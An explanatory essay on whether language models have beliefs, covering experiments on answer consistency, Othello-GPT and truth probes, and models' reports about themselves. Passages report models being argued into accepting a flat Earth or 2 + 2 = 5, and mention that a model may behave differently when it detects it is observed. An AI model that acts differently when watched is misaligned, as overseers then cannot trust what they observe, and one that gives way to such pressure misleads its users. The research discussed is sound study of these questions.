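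### Images and tools

Many language models now accept pictures as well as text. Goldstein and Levinstein note that systems such as GPT-4o and Gemini process both in much the same way as a text-only model processes words, and can relate a picture of a cat to the word "cat". An objection based only on the claim that models never encounter anything but words no longer applies to these systems.

Tools let a model act on its conclusions. Google's PaLM-E connects a language model to a robotic arm, which can pick out a bag of crisps from other things on a counter and lift it. Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and programs, break a task into steps, write the code, run tests and change the plan when a test fails. A model that can process images and use tools has some version of all three of Sellars's transitions, which go from perception into language, from one statement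 to another, and from language to action.

Pictures matter to the case for belief because the same model can draw conclusions from what it sees. Labelling them would add little by itself, since pigeons can do that too. Tools may matter more, because they let a model find out that it was wrong. If a coding agent wrongly assumes that a file exists, it gets an error message and can look elsewhere. This is closer to Colin Allen's idea of detecting one's own mistakes than a correction from a user is. But a system can have states about the world without taking any of them to be true, so we still need to ask what would make them beliefs.

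### Whether answering questions is enough

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever give the simplest argument that language models have beliefs. As Goldstein and Levinstein summarise it, models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions.

The main difficulty is what we mean by "answer". If it means producing suitable words after a question, then Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in a list, answers questions too. If it means telling someone what you think is true, then answering does require belief, but we can't tell whether a model is answering in this sense without first knowing whether it has beliefs.

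*Deflating Deflationism* argues, more cautiously, that we should attribute beliefs to a model unless we have a particular reason not to. It quotes Harnad's example of someone with a lifelong pen-pal. This person would never need to see the pen-pal to conclude that he had a mind, and Harnad thinks it would be arbitrary for them to change their view just because he turned out to be a machine. The paper applies this reasoning to belief and desire, which may not require much, but recommends more caution about consciousness.

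On this view, a few odd mistakes don't show that a model lacks beliefs. Models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so this is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Similarly, many people say two when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know it was Noah's ark, and we still think they have beliefs about Noah.

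The strongest reason for doubt is how models learn. We trust the pen-pal's letters because we know of hardly any way to write a lifetime of sensible letters without having beliefs. A language model has trained on an enormous number of sentences by people who had beliefs, and may be able to produce similar sentences without having any. *Deflating Deflationism* argues that attempts to show a model has no mind by appealing to its origins tend to assume their conclusion. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that imitation rules out belief. But the same letters can still be weaker evidence of belief when they come from a system that learned by imitating letters, so we should then look for evidence that is harder to imitate.

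Goldstein and Levinstein think such evidence would have to come from action. They are fairly confident that models have internal states that represent the world, but they doubt that anyone has shown stable dispositions to act on those states. There are some promising signs of these dispositions. In a game where one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses, GPT-3 tended to offer more if it had already played the other role. Coding agents carry out much longer plans. But users set the agents' goals, each session usually starts from scratch, and training may leave a model with a mix of tendencies that don't form a single set of goals.

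Some of these doubts are about desire more than belief. A locksmith pursuing a customer's goal still has beliefs about the lock. Somebody who forgets every conversation when it ends can still have beliefs during it. The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that we can only believe what we are able to give up in response to evidence. This seems to be a problem for models, since their weights stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still change its answers within a conversation when it gets new information.

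Small changes in the wording of a question can lead a model to behave very differently, and a state that guides behaviour only under one wording is a poor candidate for a belief. Researchers can measure how often rewording has this effect.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Alex Smolin, an economist, and Bryan Wilder, a computer scientist, measured it in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They reasoned that if a model has a degree of belief about something, that one degree of belief should explain its answers to many different questions. They tested nine models on three kinds of case:

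- Given a patient's medical and personal details, does the patient have chronic kidney disease?
- Given the transcript so far of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to find out who among them is secretly a werewolf, is a particular player one?
- Given a description of a social science experiment, will the average result be higher in condition A than in condition B?

There were 500 cases of each kind, and each model got 16 questions about every case. Three asked how likely it was that the answer was yes, one as a number, one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice between ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these let the model choose its own standard for deciding. Four gave a minimum probability, four offered a bet, and four said how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other.

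Smolin and Wilder then supposed that behind all 16 answers to a case there was a single hidden number, z, between 0 and 1. They didn't look for it inside the model. They estimated it from the answers, much as an examiner estimates a student's ability from a set of marks. For each yes-or-no question, they assumed that

ln[P / (1 − P)] = α + β × ln[z / (1 − z)],

where P is the probability that the model says yes and ln is the natural logarithm. Each question has its own α and β, and β must be positive, so a higher z always makes a yes more likely. Without restrictions like this the test would be too easy to pass, because a complicated enough formula can squeeze any behaviour at all out of one number. The value of z at which yes and no are equally likely is the model's threshold for that question. A large β means that the model switches sharply from no to yes around the threshold, and a small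 one means that its choices are noisy.

One of the patients was a 70-year-old man with no diabetes or high blood pressure. Suppose a model's z for him is 0.15 and β is 3 for every question (both numbers are invented). If the instructions are to screen anyone with at least a 10 per cent chance of disease, and the model follows them exactly, its threshold is 0.1, which makes α about 6.59. The right-hand side is then 6.59 − 3 × 1.73, or about 1.39, and P is about 0.8. The table gives the result for all four levels that Smolin and Wilder used. In each row, anyone who wants only the best average result should make the same choice under all three descriptions.

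| Minimum probability for a yes | The same choice as a bet | The same choice in terms of mistakes | P if z is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Win 19 points or lose 1 | Missing the disease is 19 times as bad as a needless test | 0.97 |
| 10% | Win 9 or lose 1 | 9 times as bad | 0.80 |
| 20% | Win 4 or lose 1 | 4 times as bad | 0.26 |
| 33.3% | Win 2 or lose 1 | Twice as bad | 0.04 |

This is like the test of the fox at the barn, because the information about the patient stays the same while the reasons for acting on it change.

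### How well the number predicted the answers

Smolin and Wilder used most of the cases to estimate α and β for each question, and kept 20 per cent for testing. In each test case, they worked out z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also worked out z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers.

One measure of the predictions was the share of pairs they ranked in the right order, which Herrnstein and colleagues also used to score their pigeons. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked between 80 and 95 per cent of pairs correctly and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models, whose choices had only a weak and noisy relationship with z.

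The number also worked for kinds of questions that hadn't been used in the fitting. For example, Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to minimum probabilities and costs in two of the subjects, then used it to predict bets in the third. The predictions remained accurate for the best models but got much worse for weaker ones. Using two hidden numbers for each case instead of one made almost no difference. If a model had been mixing its estimate of the disease with some separate tendency that varied from patient to patient, a second number should have helped.

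Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent choice in other words. They may still have had a degree of belief despite this apparent contradiction. In the example, a model whose threshold for the 9-to-1 bet was 0.25 instead of 0.1 would accept it only about 13 per cent of the time, but would recommend screening 80 per cent of the time when told that the minimum for screening was 10 per cent. The same value of z explains both results, and the model is bad at turning it into a bet. The difference mostly disappeared in the strongest models.

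Smolin and Wilder studied only single decisions about questions with two possible answers, and they say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. Suppose, for example, that a hospital's risk calculator computed a patient's risk of kidney disease and compared it with whatever threshold it was given. One number would underlie all its decisions about the disease, but few people would say that it believed the patient was ill.

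Still, the calculator's programmers would have to write a rule for every type of question, and then new rules for Werewolf. The best models managed both the questions and the game without anyone writing such rules. For an interpretationist, this is close to what having a belief is. For others, it is at least better evidence of belief than sorting patients into two groups, because fewer systems without beliefs could do it.

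### Where the answers come apart

Other researchers have found that models' answers are less consistent. They mostly tested older or smaller models than the strongest ones in Smolin and Wilder's study, and they tested for different kinds of consistency.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option had four qualities, such as efficacy and safety, rated low, medium or high, and each was better than the other in at least one way. Freedman and Toni used a model's earlier choices to estimate how much weight it gave to each quality. These weights correctly predicted 80.4 per cent of its new choices, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the drugs had an irrelevant quality, such as the thickness of the border on the label, the models named it as their main reason in at most 0.3 per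 cent of cases. When all four qualities were relevant, the models named the quality with the most influence as their main reason 61 per cent of the time.

They also gave each model the same choice 12 times, changing the order of the qualities and which option came first. Two answers to the same choice agreed only about 73 per cent of the time. Some of this inconsistency is probably harmless, because a person might also go back and forth between two nearly equal drugs. But the order of a list has no bearing on which drug is better. Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have at most a weak form of belief in Schwitzgebel's superficial sense, limited to the kind of decision they tested. Even this may claim too much, since the weights could show what a model favours instead of what it takes to be true. The models' instructions were to choose whatever would most improve patients' health over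 five years, so a heavy weight on efficacy might be a belief that efficacy matters most for health, or just a habit of choosing effective drugs.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, compared models' confidence with their bets. They asked models how likely certain future events were, then offered them bets at the odds from a forecasting site. If a model puts the chance of an event at 60 per cent and the site's odds imply 75, the model should bet against the event, because the odds overstate its chance by the model's own estimate. No model bet consistently with its own estimates more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models did so less than half the time. Yet six of the seven models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so they did seem to understand the task.

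A sensible change of mind after seeing the market's odds would not explain the models' bets, because a model that moved from 60 to, say, 70 per cent should still bet against the event, only less heavily. A better defence is that the models' bets agreed with each other. When Pal and colleagues changed how much the models were supposed to care about risk, the models mostly bet on the same side as before. So the bets may have followed some estimate other than the one the models gave when asked, or a simple habit, such as always backing the favourite.

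The models did somewhat better on other tests. They tended to use a search tool more when they were less confident in an answer, and to keep their answer more often when they were confident and a user challenged it, but both tendencies were moderate. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) similarly reports that models mostly fail to use their confidence to decide when not to answer, even when mistakes carry large penalties.

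In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to argue models out of the things they should be surest of. They were looking for core beliefs, which people normally keep even when they can't answer an argument against them, because so many other beliefs depend on them. Each conversation began with a false claim: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was faked, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, or that 2 + 2 = 5. The models rejected these claims at first. The researchers then appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model can't really know anything it learned from data, used its earlier concessions against it, and criticised how it argued.

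All eight models from October 2025 gave in, typically within three to eight turns, and emotional pressure was enough. Some of the eight from February 2026 resisted emotional pressure but gave in to the arguments about knowledge and about their own way of arguing. The researchers counted a model as having given in if it accepted the false claim or refused to judge either way in at least one of five conversations, so we don't know how often this happens. They also didn't test people.

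A model that can be talked into a flat Earth may still have believed the Earth was round, since people also lose beliefs for bad reasons. The models may also have been playing along. After GPT-4o accepted the flat Earth, it described the horizon as an edge and the sun as a lamp moving across a ceiling, which someone could do just as well for a story. More worryingly, nothing in these conversations was evidence about the shape of the Earth. The chimpanzees were swayed less by a repeated rattle than by new information. By that standard, the models gave up their answers too easily, even if those answers were beliefs.

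| Study | Models |
|---|---|
| Smolin and Wilder | GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 3 (three sizes) |
| Freedman and Toni | GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B, Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning |
| Pal and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small |
| Sokol and colleagues, October 2025 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek Chat and Reasoner |
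| Sokol and colleagues, February 2026 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Flash previews, newer DeepSeek Chat and Reasoner |

The difference in models probably explains part of the disagreement, since Smolin and Wilder, like Sokol and colleagues, found fewer inconsistencies in newer or more capable models. The methods also differ. Smolin and Wilder allowed each question its own threshold, so a model that was consistently too cautious about bets could still do well, whereas Pal and colleagues counted any bet on the wrong side as a failure. Pal and colleagues also measured confidence partly by asking for a bare "T" or "F", while Smolin and Wilder always told the model to reason before it answered. A model's estimate may change while it reasons, so it is unclear whose estimate the answer reflects.

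### Who would hold the belief

When a chatbot says that Jamie is probably the werewolf, several things might believe it. One is the model, meaning the network with its fixed weights, which may be taking part in thousands of conversations at once. Another is the model in this conversation, with everything said so far. A third is the persona, the character the model presents to the user, which could appear in many conversations.

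Smolin and Wilder tested how much difference the conversation makes. They took 30 cases of each kind and had a model reason about each one five separate times, without asking for a number. They then continued from each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability each time, which gave 25 answers per case. They tested only two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2.

About half of the variation among answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Suppose the average answers after the five pieces of reasoning have a variance of 25, and answers after the same piece also have a variance of 25. The share that depends on the reasoning is then 25 / (25 + 25), or one half. This share can be one half even when the answers vary little, such as when all 25 answers about a patient lie between 10 and 20 per cent, so it doesn't mean that half of what a model believes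 depends on the conversation.

A follow-up experiment measured this differently. The researchers replayed the same reasoning before each of the 16 questions and tried to predict some answers from others. Predictions were better, sometimes much better, when all the answers followed the same reasoning. But answers that followed one piece of reasoning usually still helped to predict answers that followed another.

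It seems best to attribute some beliefs to the model and others to the conversation. If a model says that Paris is the capital of France in almost every conversation, there is no harm in saying that the model believes it. But suppose it reasons its way to suspecting Jamie in one conversation and to trusting Jamie in another. Attributing both beliefs to the model would make it contradict itself, so it seems better to attribute each belief to its own conversation. The two conversations then disagree, as two people might after reading the same transcript. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly suggest dealing with unstable answers by treating each session as a different agent with its own beliefs.

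This response is useful, but it shouldn't excuse every inconsistency. It may explain why a model states its confidence in one conversation and bets against it in another, but it doesn't explain why the models that Sokol and colleagues persuaded to change their answers did so within a single conversation. It also makes beliefs harder to test, since most conversations contain only a few relevant answers. Replaying the same reasoning before many questions is a good way to get more.

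We can't learn about personas from the experiment, because Smolin and Wilder didn't vary them. Some people think that describing a model's beliefs is always like describing a character in a novel, useful for following the story but not literally true. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, objects that role-play normally requires someone to play the role. An actor who plays a flat-earther has his own beliefs about the Earth, and they explain his behaviour offstage. Shevlin prefers to say models may have beliefs to a limited degree, and in some respects more than others.

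Researchers could test the persona view by asking one model the same 16 questions in several roles. If the model answered differently as a nervous doctor than as a relaxed one, but the same z explained both sets of answers, the roles would differ only in how they acted on a shared belief. If each role needed its own z and kept it across conversations, the case for saying that the personas have their own beliefs would be stronger.

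## Whether states inside a language model that separate true from false are beliefs

Smolin and Wilder estimated a model's degree of belief from its answers, without looking inside the model. But researchers can also record every number that a network computes while it processes a sentence, and they might find one pattern of activations for true sentences and another for false ones. Such a difference would be a reliable differential response, and we can doubt that it amounts to belief for the same reason we can doubt that a pigeon's pecks do. The network might sort sentences in this way without taking any of them to be true.

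### Reading a game board from activations

Probes are easiest to understand when researchers know exactly what they are looking for, as in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million Othello games. The model received only the names of squares, such as C5, with no rules or information about a board, and had to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorising games can't explain this accuracy, because a version trained without any games that began at C5, one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only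 0.02 per cent.

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes:

1. They ran the network on unfinished games and recorded the activations in one layer after the latest move.
2. They used the rules of Othello to work out whether each square was really black, white or empty.
3. They trained a classifier to predict this from the activations alone, using 80 per cent of the examples.
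4. They tested the classifier on the other 20 per cent.

A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time. The best probe was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time. This probe was itself a small neural network, so it might have worked out the board from traces of the moves, with little help from Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues therefore trained similar probes on a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights. Its activations still carry some information about the moves, but these probes were still wrong about 26 per cent of the time. The trained network must therefore do most of the computation that turns moves into a board.

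Linear probes, which only multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results, did much worse, with error rates above 20 per cent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe was right 99.6 per cent of the time when it was trained to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. This makes sense, because whether a move is legal depends on whose discs are where, whatever their colour. Black discs belong to the player about to move on odd turns and to the opponent on even turns, so to get colour from ownership a probe would have to swap the labels every other turn, which a weighted sum can't easily do.

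The network might contain this information without using it. Li and colleagues tested this by editing the activations mid-game until the probe gave a different reading for one square. They compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal ones it left out. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. It even worked for boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

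However, the network doesn't always rely on the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it sometimes worked out all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) treats such mixed behaviour as evidence that the network has a world model, an internal model of whatever produces the data, but that this model explains only part of what the network does. The board can also be recovered from other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) recovered it from seven language models with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

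Nanda and colleagues say their edits change the network's "belief state". The state of a square does combine with the states of other squares to determine which moves the network predicts, whereas the parrot's squawk can't combine with other states in this way. But Othello-GPT uses the board only to predict moves, so the state resembles a vervet's information about leopards more than a person's belief about where a disc is.

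### What a good score leaves open

A probe's score can be high just because the input gives the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, which is the best score possible from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling, the best possible from all of it. The useful measure is then

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Two probes with the same score of 0.6 can differ in how far they get from their floor to their ceiling. A probe with a floor of 0.55 and a ceiling of 0.9 has covered only 14 per cent of that distance, while one with a floor of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.7 has covered 83 per cent.

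Garg re-examined four well-known probing studies, including one on Othello and one on truth, and estimated the floor from the text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, while the text largely explained others. If a truth probe scores well above its floor, the activations separate true sentences from false ones in a way that isn't obvious from the wording.

This still doesn't show that the model believes the true sentences. An experimenter might be able to read the angle of the slot from activity in D.F.'s brain, since her hand turned the right way, but D.F. could not report the angle or reason with it. Carrying information is also not enough to make a state a belief on Dretske's account.

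Even a state that affects what the model writes may not be a belief. In pretraining, a model learns to predict both encyclopedia articles and posts from flat-earth forums. A state that separated sentences an encyclopedia would contain from other sentences would help with both, by making "the Earth is round" more likely in the article and less likely in the post. The model could use such a state all the time without believing either that the Earth is round or that it is flat.

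### When truth probes met the word "not"

A probe for truth usually gives a number between 0 and 1. For a linear probe, this is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b))),

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, w · x is their weighted sum, and b is a constant. Suppose that there are only two activations, that the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and that b is 0. A sentence with activations of 2 and −1 gets a weighted sum of 2.5 and a p of about 0.92, so the probe labels it true. Training adjusts w and b until the labels match those that people have given to the sentences.

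Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained more complex probes on OPT 6.7b, a model from 2022. They used 6,084 statements about six subjects, including animals, cities and inventions, and tested each probe on a subject it hadn't been trained on. The probes did well. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, a model Meta released in 2023, with another 10,000 statements about capitals. They then added the word "not", which the original statements almost never contained. The table gives the range of accuracy over three late layers.

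| Sentences in the test | Probes trained on affirmative sentences about other subjects | Probes also trained on the affirmative versions and on negations about another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | – |
| Negated scientific facts | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | – |
| Negated sentences about companies | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. A probe for the property "true and contains no negation" would have scored about the same, because it would label every negated sentence false. A probe that ignored the "not" would treat "the Earth doesn't orbit the Sun" like "the Earth orbits the Sun", and would score only about 18 per cent on the negated facts. The actual probes scored between these two figures, at 37 to 41 per cent, which suggests that they partly responded to whether the things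 in a sentence belonged together, regardless of the claim made about them.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tried a method from Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. Each sentence forms a pair with its negation, and training minimises

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²,

where p₊ is the probe's number for the affirmative sentence and p₋ its number for the negated one. The first part is small if the two add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should, and the other part is small if one of them is close to 0. The trouble is that a probe can do very well on this measure by giving every affirmative sentence 0.99 and every negated one 0.01. In two of the three layers, that is almost exactly what happened, even after an adjustment meant to hide the grammatical form. Accuracy ranged from 50 to 57 per cent, and 50 is the lowest score this method allows.

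Levinstein and Herrmann think adding more negations to the training set would solve only part of the problem. To train and test a probe, researchers need sentences they can label with confidence, and the true ones tend also to be widely believed, found in textbooks or easy to check online. A probe could track any of these properties instead of truth and still get a near-perfect score, which is the disjunction problem again. Researchers can use common misconceptions to separate truth from popular opinion, but they can't label the sentences they would need to separate truth from expert opinion, because nobody knows yet where the experts are wrong.

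### Four criteria for a belief-like state

The same two philosophers, Herrmann and Levinstein, later proposed four criteria for what a probe should detect, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that the state is mostly correct on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. Someone trying to understand a foreign speaker likewise starts with whether it is raining rather than with monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs so well.

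*Coherence* means that the state treats sentences consistently. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true and the negation as false. This consistency should extend to combinations of sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

*Uniformity* means that the same way of reading the state works across subjects, so a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about plants.

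*Use* means that the model relies on the state as it would rely on a belief. Suppose a user wants to save money and asks which of two record players to buy, one for $50 and one for $75. Researchers could edit the model's activations so that it represents "75 is bigger than 50" as false. If the model then recommends the $75 player as the cheaper one, it was using that state as it would use a belief.

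None of the criteria is enough alone, as these examples show:

| State | Meets | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Marks whether the things named in a sentence usually go together, and ignores "not" | Accuracy, on affirmative sentences | Coherence |
| Marks whether a sentence is true according to Ptolemy, who thought the Sun circled the Earth | Coherence | Accuracy |
| Marks true sentences in the same way for every subject, but has no effect on any later computation | Uniformity | Use |
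| Marks true comparisons between numbers and guides advice about prices, but does nothing for cities or plants | Use | Uniformity |

A probe can also extract accurate information that doesn't match the model's own view. In Levinstein and Herrmann's example, a man forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. The man's forecasts depend entirely on what his uncle thinks, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares based on his wrong predictions.

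Uniformity is the hardest of the four criteria to justify as a condition on belief. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement, since a state that took a different form for every subject would be of little use to researchers. But a model that stored facts about numbers in one way and facts about cities in another might still have beliefs about both, even if they were harder to read. Failing this criterion is therefore a reason to look for a better probe rather than to conclude that the model has no beliefs.

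### How models do on the criteria

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria to language models that generate text one token at a time. They trained linear probes on the list of numbers that each layer revises and on individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing the activations along a direction found by a probe reliably changed the model's later behaviour, which they count as evidence of use. Probes trained on varied sentences found directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate, whether they measured it with calibrated probes (whose probabilities match how often the sentences are true) or by testing a probe from one dataset on another. The results for individual heads were particularly encouraging.

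Negation may be one reason probes find limited coherence. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) explains that Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler found that truth takes up two directions in the activations instead of one. True sentences differ from false ones along the general direction whether or not they contain a "not", while the difference along the other direction reverses when a sentence is negated.

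Let t be 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, and let n be 1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones. The general direction then carries t, and the other carries t × n. In a training set without negations, n is always 1, so the two are identical and the data can't determine which one the probe uses. A probe that uses only t × n will be wrong about every negated sentence, and one that uses the sum, t + t × n, will get 0 for every negated sentence and do no better than chance on these. A probe trained on enough sentences of both kinds can learn to rely on t. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Bürger and colleagues' classifier, which used both directions, separated truths from lies with 94 per cent accuracy in Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024.

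A probe's accuracy also depends on the layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect on such facts from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 they systematically labelled true negated sentences as false and false ones as true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negations well. Levinstein and Herrmann had looked only at the last nine of LLaMA 30b's 60 layers, and they had trained their second set of probes on roughly 16,000 affirmative sentences, supplemented with about 550 negated sentences about companies or a similar set. Their results are therefore stronger evidence about what those probes could detect than about what the model contained.

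Some difficulties remain even with better probes. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* reports that, in 16 open models, common methods failed to find a reliable direction that carried over to new material, and sometimes did worse than asking the model. It also reports that models don't encode falsehood as the mirror image of truth. If so, a probe that assumes they do will make a model look less coherent than it is.

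Moderate coherence doesn't rule out belief, since people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that their results support attributing beliefs to models on some accounts, such as minimal functionalism, under which a state need only play a basic version of belief's role. The steering results matter most, because they distinguish a state that the model uses from one that only a probe can read. But a strong enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes, so steering shows that a state works as a belief only if it produces the changes that a change of belief would produce, as with the record players.

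### Whether probes need behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that even a state that met all four criteria might be acceptance rather than belief. A scientist can work with a theory without believing it, and an electrician treats every wire as live while working on it, even wires that are probably dead. Like beliefs, accepted claims guide action, fit together to some extent and occur in many subjects, so someone using a probe could easily mistake them for beliefs.

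According to Friedman and Duede, we can tell belief from acceptance by changing the situation. Belief responds to evidence and stays the same when only the stakes change, whereas acceptance depends on the stakes. If an electrician treats a wire as live but would happily bet a pound that it is dead, he never believed that it was live. A probe trained on a list of labelled sentences can't reveal this difference, because nothing is at stake in the list.

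They also worry that researchers find the concepts they were looking for. Othello-GPT seemed to have no linear representation of the board when researchers trained probes to classify pieces as black or white, but they found one when the probes classified pieces as the current player's or the opponent's. In a language model, a probe for "widely believed by experts" might give results as good as a probe for "true".

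Friedman and Duede therefore want research to start from behaviour in many settings. They borrow an example from neuroscience in which nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. Biologists had to see birds flapping their wings before they could ask what feathers contribute. Similarly, researchers found a mechanism that electric fish use to filter signals only after watching the fish hunt and learning that prey produce narrow signals, while wide ones mostly come from other fish. For language models, Friedman and Duede suggest varying the instructions, the kind of request, the available tools and how much of the conversation the model can use. They don't reject work on activations, but they think it can't be the largest part of the explanation.

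Friedman and Duede are right that a probe's direction needs an interpretation, and that much of it has to come from behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein partly agree, since their criterion of use is about what the model does. But we can't always distinguish a belief from a good imitation by behaviour alone. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, points out that odd enough beliefs can make sense of any behaviour. Block's machine would give the same answers as a believer for an hour, in every setting its programmers had thought of. And Friedman and Duede themselves mention that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it, in which case more observation could just produce more misleading behaviour.

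Goldstein and Levinstein add that we have much less behaviour to study in models than in people, but complete access to models' internals. The shortage of behaviour is less severe now that coding agents carry out long tasks. Complete access is still an advantage that nobody has when studying chimpanzees. But we can read every number inside a model and still be far from knowing what the numbers represent.

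Sokol and colleagues talked language models into agreeing that the Earth is flat. The models' replies alone don't show whether their beliefs changed or they were only playing along, but internal evidence could help. Suppose a probe had already passed tests on negations, unfamiliar subjects and common misconceptions, and editing the state it read had the expected effects. If that state still marked "the Earth is round" as true after a model agreed that the Earth is flat, this would suggest that the model was only playing along. If the state had changed too, and the model then planned a voyage on the assumption that the Earth had an edge, a change of belief would be the better explanation.

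Researchers could also combine editing with Smolin and Wilder's sixteen questions. If an internal state is the model's degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease, then raising it should make the model give a higher probability, recommend screening more readily and accept bets on the disease that it had previously refused. Changing only the consequences of a mistake should affect the decisions but not the state. A state that merely made the word "yes" more likely would fail this test if the researchers reworded the questions so that "no" meant that the patient was ill.

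## What a language model's reports about itself show about its beliefs

Asking a model what it believes would be much quicker than editing its activations to find out, and wouldn't require access to its internals. We usually find out what people believe by asking them, and the argument that D.F. had no belief about the angle of the slot relied partly on what she said about it.

Suppose a user asks a model whether a man has kidney disease. The model may answer yes, report how confident it is, and explain why it gave that answer. Each of these statements would be evidence of a belief only if it had the right cause.

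| What the model says | What would have to cause it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| "He has kidney disease" | A state with this content that also guides the model's other answers and decisions | Familiar wording, or a hint in the question |
| "I'm 80 per cent confident" | The degree of belief that guides its decisions | A habit of giving confident round numbers |
| "I said so because of his age" | The fact that really led to the answer | Knowledge of the reasons people usually give |

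The model may also say, "I believe that he has kidney disease." This need not be a report on something inside the model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) mentions Alex Byrne's view that people can find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. Someone who wonders whether they believe that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey thinks about New Jersey, not about themselves. A model that answered in this way would need no special access to its own states, and its saying "I believe that P" would be about as much evidence that it believes P as its saying "P".

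### A patient's word and a model's

We have two good reasons to believe a patient with agnosia who looks at a key and says, "I don't know what it is." First, people's reports have long agreed with what they go on to do, and this patient's did too before the illness. Second, the patient's brain works much like ours. In most people, the knowledge that lets them say "key" also lets them choose it to open a door, so when they can't say what it is, they usually can't use that knowledge for much else.

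People's reports are least reliable when they explain their own behaviour. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often make up plausible explanations for what they did without noticing. We can therefore trust what the patient says about the key and still doubt his explanation of why he chose one armchair over another.

A language model doesn't have a human brain, and it learned to talk about itself from text in which people described their own minds. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. Its description included brainstorming, picturing a family of elephants on the savanna, and reading the poem aloud several times. A human poet might well have done all this, but the model had no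 way to read anything aloud.

Later training also affects what models say about themselves. Some older versions of Anthropic's Claude were reluctant to take part in experiments on introspection, and versions trained to avoid refusals did better in them. A difference like this may show how willing a model is to talk about its states but little about the states themselves.

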